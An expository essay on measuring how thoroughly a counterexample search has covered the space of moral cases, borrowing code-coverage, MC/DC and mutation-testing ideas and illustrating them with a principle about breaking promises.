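# Measuring how much of the space of moral cases a counterexample search has covered

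## What a counterexample search does and what coverage would tell us

A counterexample search tests a general moral principle. A person or a computer program produces situations, real or invented, and checks whether the principle gives the right answer in each. One clear failure shows that the principle, as worded, is false. A long run without failures is harder to interpret, because its value depends on which situations the search tried. Coverage measures how much of the space of moral cases those situations represent. The idea comes mostly from software testing, where engineers similarly need to know what their tests left out when a program passes all of them.

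A *case* is a described situation, real or imagined, in which someone acts or could act. A *verdict* is the judgement that an act in a case is right, wrong or permissible. A *counterexample* to a moral principle is a case in which the principle's verdict differs from the one we have good reason to accept. The *case space* is the set of all cases to which the principle's author means it to apply.

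### How people and language models search

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) traces the method back at least as far as Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates replies with the case of a man who lends you his weapon while sane, then goes mad and asks for it back. Returning the weapon would pay the debt, but hardly anyone would call it just, so the proposal needs revising.

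Modern moral philosophers do much the same with more elaborate cases. Bedke's *Moral Intuition* reconstructs a sequence of cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A doctor has a single dose of a drug, which can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people think the doctor may save the five. Now suppose the doctor can save five patients only by killing a sixth, who has come in for a check-up, and transplanting the organs. Most people think that is impermissible, which makes the case a counterexample to the principle that saving the greater number is always permissible. Foot then tried the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it. She tested it with a case in which making a drug for five patients will release a chemical that kills someone in another room. The doctor does not intend that death,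 yet many people still judge the act wrong. Foot then proposed instead that duties not to harm outweigh duties to aid.

Each new case in Foot's procedure keeps most of the old one (a doctor, five lives against one) and changes the detail on which the current principle relies. This is an efficient way to find counterexamples to a principle, but it keeps the search in one small region of the space of moral cases.

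Language models can also search for counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald gave one instance of a model a concept with a proposed definition, and asked for a concrete, realistic scenario that the definition would misclassify. Another instance revised the definition to deal with the scenario, and the cycle repeated. They ran 1,200 of these cycles with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and 6,000 with a mixture of models from three companies. The 20 concepts ranged from *sandwich* and *weed* to *lie* and *cheat*. A search for counterexamples to a moral principle has the same form as this search against definitions.

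The share of counterexamples that were valid fell quickly. With Opus 4.5 also acting as judge, 69% of the first counterexamples in its own chains were valid, but only 17–30% were from the sixth round on. In the mixed chains, the share fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds. The rated accuracy of the definitions in the mixed chains stopped rising after about two rounds, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. So when a *generator* (the person, program or language model that produces the cases) stops finding valid counterexamples, that is weak evidence on its own that a definition is nearly right.

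### A principle about promises

Take this principle:

> Breaking a promise is wrong unless the promisee releases you, keeping it would cause serious harm, or it was obtained by deception.

The promisee is the person who received the promise. We can read the principle to mean that a breach is wrong if none of the three exceptions holds, and permissible if at least one does. On this reading, the principle can fail by classifying a permissible breach as wrong or a wrong breach as permissible.

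Maya promises Tom a lift to the airport on Friday morning, but stays in bed because she would rather sleep. Tom has not released her, the drive would harm nobody, and he did not lie to get the promise. The principle implies that Maya acts wrongly, and nearly everyone would agree, so the case fits the principle.

The following case seems to refute the principle. A robber holds Daniel at gunpoint, finds his wallet empty, and makes him promise to bring fifty dollars to the same corner the next day. Daniel gets home safely and never goes back. The robber has not released him from the promise, Daniel can easily spare fifty dollars, and the robber was frank about what he wanted. No exception applies, so the principle implies that Daniel does wrong, but most people would say he doesn't.

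A defender of the principle could add an exception for force. She could also argue that words spoken at gunpoint are not a promise, so the principle never applied to Daniel. Or she could accept that Daniel owes the robber fifty dollars, though few people would agree. Which reply is best matters less here than the fact that she would not have had to choose one if the search had included no threats.

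Force is only one of the things the principle omits. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick listed the conditions under which he thought common sense clearly agrees that a promise binds. They cover release, harm, fraud, whether the promiser has a clear belief about how the promisee understood the promise, conflicting prior obligations, disproportionate sacrifice by the promiser, and material changes in circumstances. If any condition fails, he wrote, "the consensus seems to become evanescent." Each condition suggests a kind of case worth trying.

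The principle may also excuse too much. Sidgwick doubted that a false statement would justify breaking a promise if the statement was only one of several reasons for making it. Suppose you agree to buy a neighbour's car for its price, condition and colour, and the neighbour has lied slightly about how often he washed it. If the lie helped at all to win your agreement, the deception clause lets you break the agreement.

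### Ten thousand missed lunches

Suppose a language model generates 10,000 cases for the promise principle and finds no counterexample. In every case, someone promises to meet a friend for lunch and then doesn't go because they don't feel like it, with different names, restaurants and excuses. The principle's verdict is always that breaking the promise is wrong, which is correct in all of these cases.

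The search has shown very little, because none of its 10,000 cases includes a release, a serious harm, a deception or a threat. Without its three exceptions, the principle becomes "Breaking a promise is always wrong", which also passes every case. The search therefore gives no reason to prefer the original principle to this plainly worse one.

A statistical bound on the rate of counterexamples applies only to the kinds of cases the generator produces, which here are all about lunches. If the 10,000 cases are independent draws and none is a counterexample, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate among such cases is below about 0.03%, the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$ equals 0.05. Generating another million cases would tighten that bound, but none of them would involve a robber.

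In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the corresponding point about machines. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a negligible fraction of them and might miss whole classes that were in some sense "critical". Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to ...".

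The remark implies only that a clean test isn't proof, so the test may still have value. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, quote a short version of the remark and then estimate an upper bound on the remaining risk, which is the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. A tester can use this bound to decide whether to continue. A moral principle that survives a varied search has likewise earned some support, but it is hard to say how varied the search was.

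Dijkstra could count the cases in his case space, but nobody can count the possible cases of broken promises. You can always turn one case into another by adding a detail, such as that the promisee is a child, that the promise is forty years old, or that a third person has relied on it. "The percentage of all possible cases" therefore has no denominator.

The gap also matters to people who test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) lists limited coverage of scenarios as a main remaining limitation.

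### Wording, difficulty and sound verdicts

The lunches show that the number of cases is a poor guide to coverage. Other things can pass for coverage more easily.

Rewording a case does not widen the range of situations a search has tried. A program could rewrite the missed lunch as a diary entry, a lawyer's memo and a sonnet, and a reader skimming these very different texts might think the search broad. But the rewriting changes no *feature* of the case, meaning a property that can affect the verdict, such as the presence or absence of consent. Rewording can still test the verdict, which one should trust less if it flips when only the phrasing changes. Bedke describes experiments by Petrinovich and O'Neill in which people slightly disapproved, on average, of an action when its description mentioned the resulting death, and slightly approved when the description mentioned the lives saved.

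The difficulty of the cases is also a poor guide to coverage, even though a hard case, one over which thoughtful people hesitate, feels like a more serious test than an easy one. A search could consist of a thousand hard cases about how much a small lie by the promisee matters, and all of them would concern deception. Almost nobody hesitates over the case of Daniel and the robber, yet it exposes a gap that those thousand cases miss.

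Coverage does not measure whether the verdicts are sound. A search can include every kind of situation on its list and still judge half of them badly. The same is true of software testing. In their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May point out that testers must check a program's outputs for correctness, but that how adequate the tests are is measured independently of the result.

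Drucker and Mahowald had five people with philosophical training and Opus 4.5 rate the same 60 counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average and the model accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and the model, the model accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. In one case, the model counted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, and four of the five people disagreed. A judge that accepts too many counterexamples would report false refutations. A judge that accepts too few would be worse for a finding of "no counterexample", because it would reject real ones. A coverage figure would not reveal either fault. The people also disagreed a good deal among themselves, so their ratings are not a definitive standard for judging the model.

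Sometimes the right verdict on a case is in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the "Desert Island" case, in which someone makes a promise in isolation to a person who then dies. Critics used it in the mid-twentieth century against act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Under the promise principle, the survivor stays bound unless harm or deception is involved, because a dead promisee cannot release the survivor. Sidgwick called the dead promisee an exceptional case whose solution "presents some difficulty". A search that includes such a case has covered something new, but it may remain unclear whether the case is a counterexample.

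### A list of items and a rule for weighting them

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* defines coverage as the degree, in per cent, to which a set of tests has exercised "specified coverage items". These items might be the statements in a program or the possible routes through it, and someone has to specify them before measuring coverage.

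For moral principles, too, coverage is the share of a stated set of items that the tested cases include. The same search can score very differently depending on which items are chosen. The 10,000 lunches score 100% against a list whose only item is "someone breaks a promise". A list drawn from the promise principle itself has four items, one for a plain breach and one for each of the three exceptions. The lunches include only one of these, so they score 25%. Sidgwick's conditions, split as finely as possible, number nine. A list with one item for the case in which all nine hold and one for the failure of each has ten items, and the lunches score 10% against it.

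Besides the list, a figure needs a rule for how much each item counts. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over the items that the cases include}}{\text{sum of } w_i \text{ over all items on the list}}$$

A plain percentage gives every item the same weight, which is itself a choice. If plain breaches received 70% of the total weight because they are so common in life, the lunches' score on the four-item list would rise from 25% to 70%. Under any weighting, an item missing from the list has no effect on the score, however much it matters morally.

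Everything else about coverage depends on these two choices. Once someone has made them, a coverage figure has three uses, all of which Zhu and colleagues describe for software.

A searcher can use coverage to decide when to stop. They pick a threshold in advance, say 90% of the listed items, and search until their cases cover that share. Without a threshold, the search ends for some other reason. Zhu and colleagues observed that software testing commonly ended when money or time ran out. The threshold is still a convention, however. They also conceded that the exact relationship between meeting a given criterion and having a correct program "remains unclear", and nobody should expect it to be clearer for ethics.

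A coverage figure may be most useful for showing the searcher which cases to write next. A score of 25% on the four-item list comes with the names of the three missing items, so the searcher knows to write a case with a release, one with a serious harm and one with a deception.

We can also use coverage to compare two searches. Forty cases spread over all four items score 100%, while the 10,000 lunches score 25%, so the smaller search is better on this measure. The comparison holds only if both scores use the same list and the same weights. If one researcher reports 100% against a private list of four items and another reports 60% against Sidgwick's ten, nobody can rank the two searches by those numbers.

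## Testing every clause of the principle: lessons from code coverage

Software testers often measure coverage against the program itself, by counting how many of its lines or decision points the tests exercise. A moral principle is also a text with parts, so a searcher can check whether the cases have tested every clause.

### From lines of code to clauses

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run at least once. *Branch coverage*, or decision coverage, is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that the tests produce. An "if" has two outcomes, so full branch coverage requires tests that make its condition true at least once and false at least once.

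To apply these measures to the promise principle, we can write it as a procedure for judging an act:

1. Mark the act permissible.
2. If the act breaks a promise, mark it wrong.
3. If the promisee has released the promiser, mark it permissible.
4. If keeping the promise would cause serious harm, mark it permissible.
5. If the promisee obtained the promise by deception, mark it permissible.

A single case can give full statement coverage. Suppose Maya breaks her promise to drive Tom to the airport, but Tom has released her from it, the drive would cause serious harm, and Tom lied to get the promise. All four "if" conditions are true, so every line runs. Branch coverage needs one more case, in which all four are false. For example, Maya keeps her promise, Tom neither released her from it nor lied to get it, and the drive causes no serious harm.

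These two cases give 100% branch coverage, and the verdict in both is "permissible". The search includes no wrongful breach, so a principle that always permits breaking promises would pass too. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to checking aircraft software, quotes a textbook's remark that statement coverage is "generally considered useless", and branch coverage does little better here.

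The coverage figure also depends on how we write the principle. We could compress the procedure into one line: if the act breaks a promise and no exception applies, mark it wrong, and otherwise mark it permissible. This version has only one decision, so Maya staying in bed because she would rather sleep and Maya driving Tom would together give full branch coverage. Full coverage does require a case of wrongful breach here, but it doesn't require a case with any of the exceptions.

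### Making each condition matter

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) is stricter. For each condition in a decision, the tests must show that the condition can change the outcome on its own. The simplest way is to use two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. The aviation industry's guidance document DO-178B required MC/DC for the most critical software on an aircraft.

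Let $B$ mean that the act breaks a promise, $R$ that the promisee has released the promiser, $H$ that keeping the promise would cause serious harm, and $D$ that the promisee obtained it by deception. Then the principle is

$$\text{Wrong} = B \land \lnot R \land \lnot H \land \lnot D$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each of the four conditions can be true or false, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The act is wrong in exactly one of them.

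For a chain of "ands" like this one, Hayhurst and colleagues give a simple rule. The tester needs one test in which every part of the chain is true and, for each part, one test in which only that part is false. A chain with $n$ parts therefore needs $n+1$ tests, which makes five for the promise principle:

| Case | $B$ | $R$ | $H$ | $D$ | Principle's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maya stays in bed because she would rather sleep. | yes | no | no | no | wrong |
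| 2. Maya drives Tom to the airport. | no | no | no | no | permissible |
| 3. Tom texts that his sister will take him, and Maya stays in bed. | yes | yes | no | no | permissible |
| 4. Maya's baby is struggling to breathe, and she goes to the hospital instead. | yes | no | yes | no | permissible |
| 5. Tom said he was flying to a funeral. Maya learns that he is going on a golf weekend, and stays in bed. | yes | no | no | yes | permissible |

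Cases 2 to 5 each differ from case 1 in one condition, and the verdict changes each time. The 10,000 missed lunches all repeat case 1, so they don't show the effect of any of the four conditions.

The pairs also help the person judging the cases, who can check whether their own verdict changes when the principle's does. Someone who thinks Maya should still have driven Tom to his golf weekend has found a counterexample to the deception clause.

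MC/DC leaves out the other 11 combinations, such as the one in which Tom lied to get the promise and later released Maya from it. It could miss a fault that appears only when two exceptions hold together, but it keeps the number of tests manageable. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software of five avionics units contained two logical expressions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. Trying every combination would need about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. A promise principle with all nine of Sidgwick's conditions, plus the condition that the act breaks a promise, would need 11 cases instead of 1,024.

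### Altering the principle

Even the five cases leave much of what the clauses mean unsettled, and *mutation testing* can reveal some of these gaps. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, describe a *mutant* as a new version of a program with one small change, such as a different constant or a negated condition. The tester runs the whole set of tests, called the test suite, on each mutant. If the suite fails on a mutant, it *kills* that mutant. The suite's *mutation score* is the share of mutants it kills.

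We can also make mutants of a principle. A case kills a mutant if the original and altered principles give different verdicts on it. If we delete the release exception, the altered principle implies that Maya acts wrongly by staying in bed after Tom's text, so case 3 kills this mutant. Cases 4 and 5 kill the mutants that lack the harm and deception exceptions. Another mutant excuses a breach only if all three exceptions hold at once, and any of cases 3 to 5 kills it.

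Two other mutants shift the harm threshold. One excuses a breach if keeping the promise would cause any harm, and the other only if it would cause a death. The five cases kill neither mutant. The drive harms nobody in cases 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the baby might die in case 4, so both mutants give the same verdict as the original in every case.

The same gap exists in software. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that should react when the altitude exceeds 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program with a badly wrong threshold could also pass them. They recommend tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501.

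Harm has no such scale, but we can still add cases on either side of the line. If the drive would give Maya a mild headache, the "any harm" mutant excuses her and the original doesn't. If it would aggravate a back injury and keep her in bed for a month, the original excuses her and the "cost a life" mutant doesn't. Closer to the line, such as when Maya would lose a day's pay, it's unclear whether the original excuses her. Such a case isn't a counterexample, but it shows that the principle is vague, which its author may want to know.

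Each mutant is also a rival principle, and a case kills it when the mutant and the original give different verdicts. Our own judgement may favour the mutant. Suppose we narrow the deception clause so that it covers a lie only if the promiser would have refused without it. The case of the neighbour who told a small lie about washing his car kills this mutant, because the original lets the buyer back out and the mutant doesn't. Anyone who thinks the buyer should go through with the sale should prefer the mutant.

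Some mutants never behave differently from the original, so no test can kill them. If we add "or releases you in writing" to a principle that already excuses every release, no case can separate the two versions. Testers exclude these *equivalent mutants* from the score, but identifying them is difficult. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that the developers' complete test suite failed to kill as equivalent. This method classed 35% of the mutants in one program as equivalent, and they say it tends to overestimate the number. A philosopher who calls two wordings equivalent because no known case separates them may be making the same error.

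### Keeping the cases that reach something new

So far the searcher has written each case by hand to fill a known gap. A *coverage-guided fuzzer* is a program that generates test inputs automatically and uses coverage to decide which ones to build on.

The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs. It picks one, makes a small random change, and runs the program on the result while recording which branches the program takes. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input. If the input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to its collection, so that later rounds can change it further. Otherwise it discards the input. Reaching a branch that sits behind many others may take a dozen changes, and the fuzzer can find them one at a time because it keeps each input that gets a little further.

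Guiding a search this way requires only a rule for what counts as new. Regehr, a computer scientist, describes a coverage metric as a function that maps each run of a program to a set of targets. For a moral principle, the targets could be the 16 combinations of conditions, and the function would map each case to its combination.

Suppose a language model starts from Maya staying in bed and changes one detail at a time. First it sends Tom to the railway station instead of the airport. No condition changes, so the search discards the case. Next it has Tom text that he no longer needs the lift. This is the first case with a release, so the search keeps it. The model then adds to this case that Tom had lied about the funeral. This is the first case with both release and deception, so the search keeps it too.

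The moral version has two weaknesses that matter less for software. First, large programs have thousands of branches, so a fuzzer can go on finding new ones for a long time, but the promise principle has only 16 combinations. Once the search has kept a case for each, it can never count another as new. Second, a fuzzer detects crashes with almost no effort, but someone has to judge each moral case. If a searcher saved work by sending the judge only the cases that the search keeps, any counterexample among the discarded cases would go unread.

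### Whether high coverage means more faults found

Tests cannot find a fault in code they never run, so very low coverage is a problem. The value of high coverage is more disputed, mainly because larger test suites tend both to have higher coverage and to find more faults. Coverage might therefore predict fault finding only because it reflects the number of tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes examined this with five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew tests at random from the ones the developers had written, and built 31,000 suites of fixed sizes ranging from 3 tests to 3,000. For each suite they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and a strict relative of MC/DC, and then counted the mutants it killed. When they ignored size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. (At 1, ranking the suites by coverage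 would also rank them perfectly by mutants killed.)

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell in every program. In Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. The stricter kinds of coverage predicted the results no better than statement coverage. They concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested parts of a program but makes a poor target.

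At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reported a more favourable result. They compared suites across many open-source projects and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of mutants killed. Adding suite size to their model did not improve it.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, tried to resolve the disagreement. They argue that comparing random test suites of equal size is misleading. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault finding. Developers also don't write tests to reach a certain number.

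Chen and colleagues simulated a developer who adds a test only if it increases coverage, using 231 real faults in Java programs. The resulting suites detected more faults, on average, than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by the mutants they killed did no better at first, but the simulated developer ran out of tests that increased coverage sooner than tests that killed more mutants. The best results came from increasing coverage as far as possible, then adding tests that killed more mutants. A similar order seems sensible for a moral search, starting with a case for each clause and then looking for cases where the principle and similar principles give different verdicts.

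Language models now write many software tests, and the size of the suite seems to matter less for these. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. Each model saw the corrected version of a method in one condition and the faulty version in another. With corrected code, models whose tests covered more branches also tended to detect more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. However, this correlation was calculated from only 13 data points, one for each model and setting, and the correlation among suites by the same model was weak. With faulty code, coverage was a poor predictor of bug detection in every comparison.

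Part of the reason is that models can mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. One method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text had the same content, but its faulty version returned "no" whenever Java stored them as different types of object. After reading this version, a model wrote a test that covered the faulty line but counted "no" as the correct result.

A search for moral counterexamples resembles the faulty-code condition because nobody knows in advance whether the principle is correct. A language model that has just read the principle may write a case that refutes it and then record the principle's verdict as the right one. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that human testers have the same tendency when they write tests from the code. It would help to get the verdicts from a judge who has not seen the principle.

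*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that coverage may soon be of little use for judging the better language models. The researchers generated 4,000 test suites with ten model configurations and four prompts. Where the suites ran successfully, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation scores still varied, from about 90% to 96% across the ten configurations. A model that can write tests this thorough could presumably cover all four conditions of the promise principle easily, so 100% coverage is the least we should expect from it.

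### The exception that nobody wrote

In the earlier example, Daniel promised a robber fifty dollars at gunpoint and never went back. He broke a promise and none of the three exceptions applies, so his row in the table of conditions is yes, no, no, no. Maya's row is the same when she stays in bed because she would rather sleep.

Daniel's case is a duplicate by every measure of clause coverage. The five cases reach full MC/DC without it, and testing all 16 combinations would not require it either, because Maya's case already covers the same combination. A search that works like a fuzzer would discard Daniel's case because it adds no coverage, and would also discard the intermediate cases that might have led to it. For example, if the language model wrote a case in which Tom nags Maya into promising, or threatens to tell her boss a secret, no condition would change. The search would never build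 on those cases, so it would be unlikely to reach one involving a gun.

Mutation testing does a little better. Deleting or adjusting the existing clauses never produces an exception for threats, but a language model that swaps words might replace "deception" with "threats". Daniel's case would then kill the mutant, and the searcher would have to decide between the two versions. But the model may never make that swap, and a perfect mutation score on other mutants would not reveal the omission.

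Software testers have long known the same problem. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of a function that can report a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The programmer's code handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one with a fatal error and one with success, give 100% coverage. A third test, with a recoverable error, would expose the bug, but it looks "redundant" because it doesn't raise the coverage figure.

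These *faults of omission* are common among the errors that survive testing. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) studied 200 errors from two large software projects for military aircraft, most of them found only after the software was in use. The largest category, with 60 errors, was omitted logic, where the code was too simple for the problem. Often a test in the program lacked a condition it needed, much as the promise principle does. Glass classified the errors by himself and let the categories overlap, so the exact share is uncertain. His sample also leaves out errors that testers caught early, so it is weak evidence about errors in general. But a principle that has survived a search is in much the same position as his software, so a missing exception is a likely remaining fault.

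How to catch the omission depends on where it arose. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in the code, the design and the requirements. Whoever wrote the promise principle may have believed that threats excuse a breach and forgotten to write it down. Asking them what the principle was meant to achieve would probably reveal this. If they never thought about threats, the omission lies in the requirements, and the question would not help.

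Suppose someone does think of Daniel, and the author adds "or by threats" to the principle. It now has five conditions, so MC/DC needs six cases. The original five cases show the effect of only four conditions, so their score falls from 100% to 80%, but only after the author has already fixed the gap.

Aviation engineers deal with this by writing their tests from the requirements, which say what the software should do, and only then measuring how much of the code those tests exercise. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that tests written from the code itself cannot reveal a requirement the programmer failed to implement. Moral principles don't come with a requirements document. The nearest substitute is a list of morally relevant features that someone drew up without starting from the principle's wording, and it would lead to Daniel's case only if it included threats.

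## Lists of morally relevant features

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn up many lists of morally relevant features, and researchers have recently extracted others from chats with language models and from the reasons people give for their moral judgements. A search based on most of these lists would not find the case of Daniel and the robber.

### What a list needs

A *taxonomy* is a list of features or kinds of case used to sort cases. To compute coverage with one, a searcher needs its *dimensions*, which are features treated as variables, and the values each dimension can take. For example, "harm" becomes a dimension when it is defined as how much harm keeping a promise would cause, with the values none, slight, serious and fatal. Every case should fit exactly one value on each dimension, or nobody can tell which values a search has covered.

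The choice of values can change a score as much as the choice of dimensions. In four of the five cases about Maya and Tom that satisfied MC/DC, driving Tom to the airport would harm nobody. In the fifth, Maya's baby is struggling to breathe, so we can label the harm "serious". The five cases cover two of the four values, or 50%. If the only values were "harm" and "no harm", the same cases would score 100%.

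A person or program, called the *coder*, then has to assign the labels. If two coders label the same cases differently, the search has two coverage scores, and there may be no good reason to prefer either.

Coders will agree more easily on a label if they can apply it before deciding whether the act was wrong. They can do this with "Did the promisee have a gun?" but not with "Was the promise fair?", because people who disagree about whether Daniel should pay will probably also disagree about whether his promise was fair. A coverage score that used the second label would depend on the moral judgements that the search was supposed to test.

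### Duties and foundations

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross published a list of *prima facie duties*, moral considerations that count for or against an act but can be outweighed by others. The textbook chapter *Health Care Ethics* gives seven: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for past wrongs), gratitude, justice, beneficence (helping others), self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). A searcher can turn each duty into a yes/no dimension by asking whether it bears on the case, though Ross didn't design the list as a coding scheme.

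Working through the list suggests cases that the wording of the promise principle doesn't. One such case involves reparation. On Thursday night Maya carelessly backs her car over her neighbour's bicycle. He will lose a day's pay if he has no lift on Friday morning, so she drives him to work and leaves Tom to take the bus to the airport. Tom hasn't released her, he didn't deceive her, and a lost day's pay is probably not a serious harm, so the principle implies that she acts wrongly. Many people would disagree, so this may well be a counterexample.

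Ross's list is less useful for finding Daniel's case, because it has no entry for how the promisee got the promise. A coder would probably mark fidelity and little else for Daniel, and would code Maya the same way when she stays in bed. Some coders would refuse to mark even fidelity, because they think a forced promise creates no duty. *Common Morality* (Stratton-Lake, 2005), a review of a book by the philosopher Bernard Gert, reads Ross's principles as statements about what gives us moral reasons to act. On that reading, a coder who marks fidelity has already judged that Daniel has some reason to pay the robber, so the label fails the test that coders can apply it before reaching a verdict.

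The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed Moral Foundations Theory, a theory of what people condemn. Its standard version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, each foundation is a partly innate source of moral intuitions, and cultures develop each one to different degrees. Clifford and colleagues turned the theory into test material in the Moral Foundations Vignettes (2015). Each vignette describes in one short sentence an act meant to violate a single foundation.

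A broken promise has no obvious place among the five foundations. Maya's breach might go under fairness, since Tom was relying on her, or under loyalty, if he is a close friend. Daniel owes the robber no loyalty. A coder might put his case under care because of the gun, but that describes the robber's act rather than Daniel's. Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth foundation, which the vignettes include, and the threat would fit naturally there. Whether this taxonomy has a place for Daniel's case depends on which version of the theory the searcher uses.

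Psychologists dispute moral foundations theory. Kurt Gray and others argue that people condemn acts because they perceive harm in them, even when the acts look harmless to an observer, so the five foundations are all varieties of perceived harm. Other researchers have proposed different lists, and the theory's supporters have split fairness into equality and proportionality. A searcher can use the foundations as labels without settling these disputes. Her larger problem is that the theory describes what people find wrong, while a counterexample needs a verdict we have good reason to accept. She can still use the foundations to find where people's intuitions are likely to diverge, which are sensible places to look, but they don't include details such as whether Tom released Maya from her promise.

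### Moral values taken from data

A researcher can collect the moral values that turn up in real conversations instead of starting from a theory. (A moral value here is something like honesty, not a value of a dimension, such as "slight" or "serious".) In 2025, Huang, Durmus and colleagues did this with Anthropic's model Claude in *Values in the Wild*. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February and used a language model to pick out the 308,210 in which the reply called for subjective judgement.

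Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values shown in each conversation's replies. The researchers counted any normative consideration that seemed to guide a reply, even if the reply didn't mention it. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested ways to reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 distinct values. The researchers grouped similar labels with a clustering algorithm and edited the group names by hand. The resulting hierarchy had 266 groups at the lowest level, 26 above those, and five at the top: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

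A searcher can get very different coverage scores from a hierarchy like this by choosing which level to count. Suppose she writes five cases, each involving one value from a different top-level category. She has covered 100% of the top level, 19% of the 26 groups, about 2% of the 266 groups and 0.15% of the individual values. No level is correct for every purpose. The individual labels separate "patient autonomy" from "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy", a distinction that might matter for a principle about consent to surgery but hardly matters for one about lifts to the airport.

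The list also reflects what people use Claude for. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all the values found. The most common was "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, followed by "professionalism" in 22.9%, and "thoroughness" was also in the top five. These are virtues of a good assistant, and a case about thoroughness is unlikely to refute the promise principle. To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues also discarded any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a searcher looking for an exception that nobody has thought of would want those rare features.

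The Moral Dilemma Dataset (2026) offers a list closer to the searcher's needs, because it is short enough to go through by hand and comes from people judging whether someone had acted wrongly. It groups 3,783 value expressions into a taxonomy of 60 values. The expressions come from the reasons people wrote for their judgements of moral dilemmas. However, people can cite only what the dilemmas in front of them bring to mind, so the list would miss any value that mattered in none of those dilemmas.

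### The same values with different facts

A coder can use a list of moral values to record what is at stake in a case, but two cases with the same values at stake can still deserve different verdicts.

*Morality versus Slogans* (Gert, 1989) describes someone who causes another person pain because it is the only way to save that person's life. Gert argues that every rational person would allow this if the person being saved consents, but that rational people will disagree if the person refuses. Saving life and avoiding pain matter in both versions. Adding autonomy to the list doesn't help much to tell them apart, because autonomy is also at stake in both. The two versions differ in a fact, whether the person consented.

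Intention can make the same kind of difference. Suppose an air force bombs a bridge that the enemy needs, knowing that the blast will kill ten civilians nearby. Now suppose it bombs a village to kill ten civilians, because their deaths will frighten the government into surrendering. A coder with a list of values would record civilian lives and an earlier end to the war for both attacks, but many people who would accept bombing the bridge would condemn bombing the village.

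The problem is worse for the promise principle, because all three of its exceptions concern facts. Maya might stay in bed after Tom texts that his sister will take him, or without any such text. Her comfort and her promise are at stake in both cases, so a search that included only one of them would cover just as many items on a list of values as a search that included both. But it would miss either the release exception or the plain breach.

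A list of facts has the opposite weakness, because there are far too many facts. The colour of Maya's car and the day of the week are both facts about the case, so someone has to decide which facts could matter.

### Gert's rules and questions

Gert provided ten moral rules and a way to find the relevant facts. The rules prohibit killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving of freedom, depriving of pleasure, deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. He held that they apply to everyone but have exceptions. For example, you may break a promise to meet someone at the movies if necessary to save a life.

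Gert's rules are easy to use as a taxonomy, but they are coarse, since every broken promise falls under the same rule. They also leave out failures to help, because Gert counted helping others as an ideal that morality encourages but, outside special roles and circumstances, does not require. Stratton-Lake objects that we often think people must help when doing so would require little or no sacrifice. A searcher could classify such cases under Ross's beneficence, but not under Gert's rules.

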